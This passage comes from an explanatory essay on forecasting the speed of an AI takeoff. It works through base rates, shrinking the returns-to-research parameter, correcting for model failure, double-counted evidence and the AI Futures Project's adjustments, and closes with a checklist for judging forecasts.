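The factor of four needs its own justification, because the model's 50% doesn't show how strong the evidence was. If the modeller began at even odds and ended at 50%, the evidence was neutral. If the modeller began at 10%, the evidence must have been nine times as likely under a fast takeoff as without one. The forecaster can estimate the factor directly by asking how likely the evidence would be in each case. For example, a 60% chance of seeing research returns as high as the published ones if takeoff will be fast, and a 15% chance if it won't, would give a factor of four.

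This method is right when the evidence played no part in setting the base rate and the forecaster can estimate both probabilities. Averaging the log-odds moves the odds from 1:9 to 1:3, which is equivalent to treating the model as evidence with a likelihood ratio of three.

### Shrinking the returns to research

Both methods so far leave the model unchanged. The forecaster can also apply the outside view earlier, to one of the model's inputs. The obvious choice is *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

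Suppose, again for illustration, that *r* averages 1.0 in other fields, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and that the estimate for AI is 1.6, with a standard error of 0.6.

1. The weight on AI's own estimate is the variance between fields divided by the total variance: 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.31.
2. The combined value is 1.0 + 0.31 × (1.6 − 1.0) = 1.18.
3. The remaining standard deviation is √(0.4² × 0.6² / (0.4² + 0.6²)) = 0.33.
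4. On a bell curve with that mean and spread, the chance that *r* exceeds 1 is about 71%.

AI's estimate alone would have given 84%. Combining the two estimates applies the same shrinkage that Kahneman and Tversky recommended to planners, but the weight comes from the two spreads rather than from a record of past predictions.

Replacing the 1.6 with Ho and Whitfill's published estimate for language models, 1.89, gives a combined value of 1.31 and an 83% chance that *r* exceeds 1. Using Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 instead gives a combined value of 1.03 and a 53% chance. Both calculations are rough because they treat the published ranges as 95% intervals of a bell curve, though the ranges are lopsided.

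The reference class is harder to replace. Estimates of *r* for computer chess and computer vision lie between about 0.8 and 1.3, so an average of 1.0 is plausible, but two neighbouring fields barely make a reference class. The assumed spread of *r* between fields may also be too small. Forethought lists efficiency doubling times from 25 days, for training systems that play the video game Dota, to 16 months, for training image recognition. If the standard deviation of *r* between fields were 0.8, AI's own estimate would get 64% of the weight, and the chance that *r* exceeds 1 would rise to 79%.

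Shrinking a parameter makes sense when AI is plausibly a member of the class and nobody used the class to produce AI's estimate. Shrinking can also represent a mixture of the two views. A commenter on *Model Combination and Adjustment* describes research by Monteith and colleagues in which weighting combinations of models predicted better than Bayesian model averaging. Takeoff may be such a mixture, with a feedback loop that speeds up, but less than AI's own data suggest.

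### From *r* to an answer

Whether ten doublings fit into the first year also depends on how fast progress starts, so the 71% is not yet an answer to the question.

In the growth equation with β set to 1, each doubling takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. Adding up the lengths of ten doublings gives the smallest *r* at which they fit into twelve months. The last column gives the chance that *r* is at least that large, using the mean of 1.18 and standard deviation of 0.33.

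| Length of the first doubling | *r* needed | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.94 | 77% |
| 1.5 months | 1.08 | 63% |
| 3 months | 1.38 | 28% |
| 4.5 months | 1.67 | 7% |

The same beliefs about *r* therefore give anything from 7% to 77%. Forethought's rough guess for the first doubling is one to two months, while Chan and colleagues used 4.5 months. Weighting the four rows equally gives 44%. That is close to the 43% interpolated from Davidson and Houlden, but partly by luck, because equal weights on these rows are arbitrary.

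### Allowing for model failure

The 44% assumes that the model is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that every calculated probability has this condition attached. To remove it, they use

P(X) = P(X | model sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

"Probing the Improbable" examines calculations that put the risk of a catastrophe extremely low, such as those for the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the risk is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of a flaw.

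Ord and colleagues divide soundness into three parts: the theory must be adequate, the model must apply it adequately, and the calculations must be correct. For the takeoff example, a forecaster might give an 80% chance that the growth equation still holds when AI does the research. If it does, there might be an 80% chance that the model includes the bottlenecks that matter. With a 95% chance of no serious mistake in the calculations, the product is about 60%. If the model is unsound, the forecaster falls back on the 10% base rate:

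0.6 × 44% + 0.4 × 10% = 30%

This is a linear pool with a weight of 60% on the model. In the formula, that weight is the chance that the model is sound, and critics can dispute each of its parts. The 30% happens to match the first, much cruder calculation, although almost every number used to calculate it is different.

Ord and colleagues note that the correction matters little for moderate probabilities when flaws are rare. Takeoff models are flawed often enough that the correction matters at every probability, though most at the extremes. With the same weights, a model output of 99% becomes 63%, and an output of 2% becomes 5%.

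Even a 95% chance that the calculations are correct may be too high. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, and audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in everyday use.

The model behind the *AI 2027* scenario had flaws of all three kinds, as the AI Futures Project explained when it replaced the model in December 2025. With typical inputs, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. Correcting the estimate of how much early automation speeds up research added about two of those five years. The old model had assumed that ideas do not get harder to find, a flaw of theory, and it also contained a programming error. Including experimental compute, which the old model had left out, added another year.

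A second model reduces the chance of being left with no sound model only if it can be sound when the first is not. If two models each have a 39% chance of being unsound, independently of each other, the chance that both are unsound is 15%. If both use the growth equation, which has a 20% chance of being wrong, that chance rises to about 25%.

### Counting the same trend twice

Pooling a trend with a causal model fitted to that trend counts the same evidence twice. In the example with a prior of 10%, evidence with a factor of four raised the probability to 31%. If that evidence is a trend in AI capabilities, and the forecaster then treats the output of a model built on the trend as another, independent factor of four, the odds become 16 to 9, or 64%.

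The AI Futures Model starts from METR's time horizon trend and uses it to set how much effective compute full coding automation requires. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, reported that replacing a faster-than-exponential trend with a plain exponential, while keeping the other inputs the same, delayed automated coding by five years, to 2034. Anyone who averages this model with METR's own extrapolation therefore gives that one trend most of the weight.

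The overlap can also come from the inputs. Lifland and colleagues presented a simple extrapolation of AI's research taste alongside the November output of their full model, but they had used the full model to judge which inputs to the extrapolation were plausible. The two dates are therefore not fully independent.

Revenue overlaps less with the METR evidence, because a mistake in how METR times its tasks would not affect it. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project extrapolated AI companies' revenue, then about $20 billion and rising 4.1-fold a year, and found that it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The method is crude, as the group says, because fast-growing industries have always levelled off.

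### Pooling answers to different questions

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, seems to offer a figure the example can use. Eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting gave a median 20% chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%.

Their question was whether effective compute would grow as much in any two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That required three times the old pace, rather than the five times required here. Unlike the question here, theirs counted hardware as well as software, and it had a deadline, so a forecaster who expected a very fast takeoff in 2032 would have given a low probability.

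The deadline alone can create a false disagreement. Suppose someone gives a 25% chance that AI will automate research early enough, a 50% chance of a fast takeoff if it does, and no chance otherwise. Their probability of a fast takeoff by the deadline is 12.5%, and their probability given early enough automation is 50%. Averaging the two gives 31%, which is wrong for both questions.

METR also asked for forecasts assuming that AI outperforms human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians were 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, which closed most of the gap between the groups. On the stronger assumption that a panel of experts agrees AI can replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. This last assumption is the closest to the question here,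 but the answers come from 18 people and sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

### How the AI Futures Project adjusts its model

The AI Futures Project publishes its model's raw output next to its members' "all-things-considered views", which are forecasts they have adjusted by judgment. Eli Lifland, one of the members, made the following adjustments in December 2025.

| Forecast | Model | Adjusted |
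|---|---|---|
| Median date for full automation of coding | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| 90th percentile of that date | 2062 | 2085 |
| From automated coding to superintelligence in under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| From automated coding to superintelligence in under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland moved the dates later mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, and partly because data shortages might slow progress. But Lifland forecast a faster takeoff than the model did. Lifland thought unknown mistakes would tend to make takeoff slower than the model predicted, but gave more weight to what it omitted, such as the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. AI companies could also move to kinds of research that need less compute.

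We can use the model-failure formula to check whether such an adjustment is coherent. Suppose Lifland thought the model had a 60% chance of being sound. Raising the probability of a takeoff within three years from 43% to 60% would then require a probability of about 85% if the model was unsound. A general allowance for error can't justify a figure that high, so the adjustment is reasonable only if the omitted mechanisms support it.

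Kokotajlo kept the model's median date but widened the range in both directions, giving a 9% chance of extreme developments by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. He trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on dates, and expected little new evidence about takeoff in the following year.

The forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August the group changed its dates only slightly but felt somewhat more confident, because it had improved its model and evidence. Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic badly surprised the group.

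Lifland had moved the dates later because an earlier adjustment in that direction seemed to have worked. One success is weak evidence of which direction the next error will take. Kokotajlo's wider range was the safer response to unknown flaws because it allowed for errors in either direction.

### Keeping only the simulations that fit

After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched an AI speed-up of about 1.7 times. This is a standard way to condition a model on data, but the new forecast came from a small and unusual part of the model.

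A simplified example shows the risk. Suppose a model's simulations fall into three groups, with these illustrative numbers.

| Speed-up from AI by November 2026 | Share of simulations | Takeoff is fast in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 80% | 20% |
| 1.4 | 16% | 50% |
| 1.7 | 4% | 90% |

Before the measurement, the chance of a fast takeoff is 28%. Keeping only the simulations that match 1.7 raises it to 90%.

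If the measurement is exact, the filter is right but the model has lost credibility, because it gave the observation only a 4% chance. As with the real model, someone who began 90% confident in this one might now be only 55% confident. The model gives fast takeoff a 90% chance. If another account of AI research gives it a 30% chance, the forecast is 0.55 × 90% + 0.45 × 30% = 63%.

If the measurement is noisy, the model may be fine but the filter is too strict. Suppose the measured speed-up has a standard error of 0.3. A simulation with a true speed-up of 1.4 would be about 61% as likely to produce a reading of 1.7 as one with a true speed-up of 1.7, and a simulation at 1.2 would be about 25% as likely. Weighting the simulations by these numbers, instead of discarding the ones that don't match, gives a 37% chance of a fast takeoff, so the 90% is too high here too.

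The noisy case seems closer to the truth, since METR was unsure of both the overall pace and AI's share of the acceleration. Tadepalli doubts that AI's share is so large, partly because growth in compute could explain some of the acceleration. In Ryan Greenblatt's model, if Anthropic's experimental compute had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone would have made progress about 1.24 times as fast.

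Tadepalli's other reason is that AI appears to help researchers much less than Greenblatt's model requires. In that model, AI speeds up overall progress by a factor of about 1.6 only if it makes each researcher seven times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that Anthropic would then rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such a trade, the median respondent would give up 40% of headcount to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. That implies researchers are about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress is only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

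The survey probably understates the effect, since it compared new AI with older AI rather than with no AI, and it covered a different company. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be higher. But a forecaster who accepted the survey's figure would keep the simulations near 1.2 in the table and get 20%, so the choice of what to match affects the forecast more than the filtering does.

Filtering is also limited to explanations the model already contains. In the simulations that survive Lifland and colleagues' filter, AI typically has good research taste, which leads to rapid progress later. If extra experimental compute caused much of the speed-up, the filter has kept the wrong simulations.

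### Which inputs matter

The worked forecast of 30% combines a shrunken *r*, four equally likely starting speeds, a 60% chance that the model is sound, and a 10% base rate if it isn't. The table shows the forecast when one of these is changed at a time.

| Change | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Base rate is 1% | 27% |
| Base rate is 20% | 34% |
| Chance that the model is sound is 30% | 20% |
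| Chance that the model is sound is 90% | 41% |
| AI's own estimate of *r* is 1.07 (Tadepalli) | 22% |
| AI's own estimate of *r* is 1.89 (Ho and Whitfill) | 37% |
| *r* varies twice as much between fields | 39% |
| No shrinkage of *r* | 46% |
| First doubling takes 1 month | 50% |
| First doubling takes 4.5 months | 8% |

The starting speed matters most, yet people debating takeoff focus far more on whether *r* exceeds 1. Evidence about how quickly an automated research team could finish its first improvements would therefore be especially valuable. The base rate matters least, because the forecast uses it only when the model fails.

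That would change if the forecaster used the base rate as a prior. With a base rate of 1%, updating on evidence with a Bayes factor of four gives 4%. Combining the same base rate with a model output of 50% gives 9% if the forecaster averages the log-odds and 26% if they average the probabilities. Two people who agree on every input can therefore differ more than sixfold, so a forecast is hard to interpret unless its author names the formula.

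### A checklist for other people's forecasts

1. **The question.** Look for stated start and end points, a measure of progress and a baseline period. Check whether the probability assumes full automation or includes the chance that it never comes.
2. **The reference class.** Find out how the forecaster chose the cases, how many there are, and whether their outcomes were known first.
3. **Shared evidence.** Trace each estimate back to its data. Five forecasts based on one report are closer to one source than to five.
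4. **The formula.** Check that the forecaster names it and gives a reason for the weights. Recalculate with another formula to see whether the choice matters.
5. **Model failure.** Ask what chance the forecaster gives of the model being unsound, and what they would then believe. A probability near 0% or 100% that comes straight from a model deserves particular suspicion.
6. **Adjustments.** Compare the raw output with the final forecast. Each change should have a stated cause, a direction and a size.
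7. **Surprises.** If new data led to the forecast, find out how likely the old model made those data and how large the measurement error is. Confidence in a badly surprised model should have fallen.
8. **The most important input.** Identify the one number that moves the answer most, and see whether evidence or a guess supports it.
9. **The next update.** A good forecast comes with an observation, preferably one due within a year, that would change it, and an estimate of how much.
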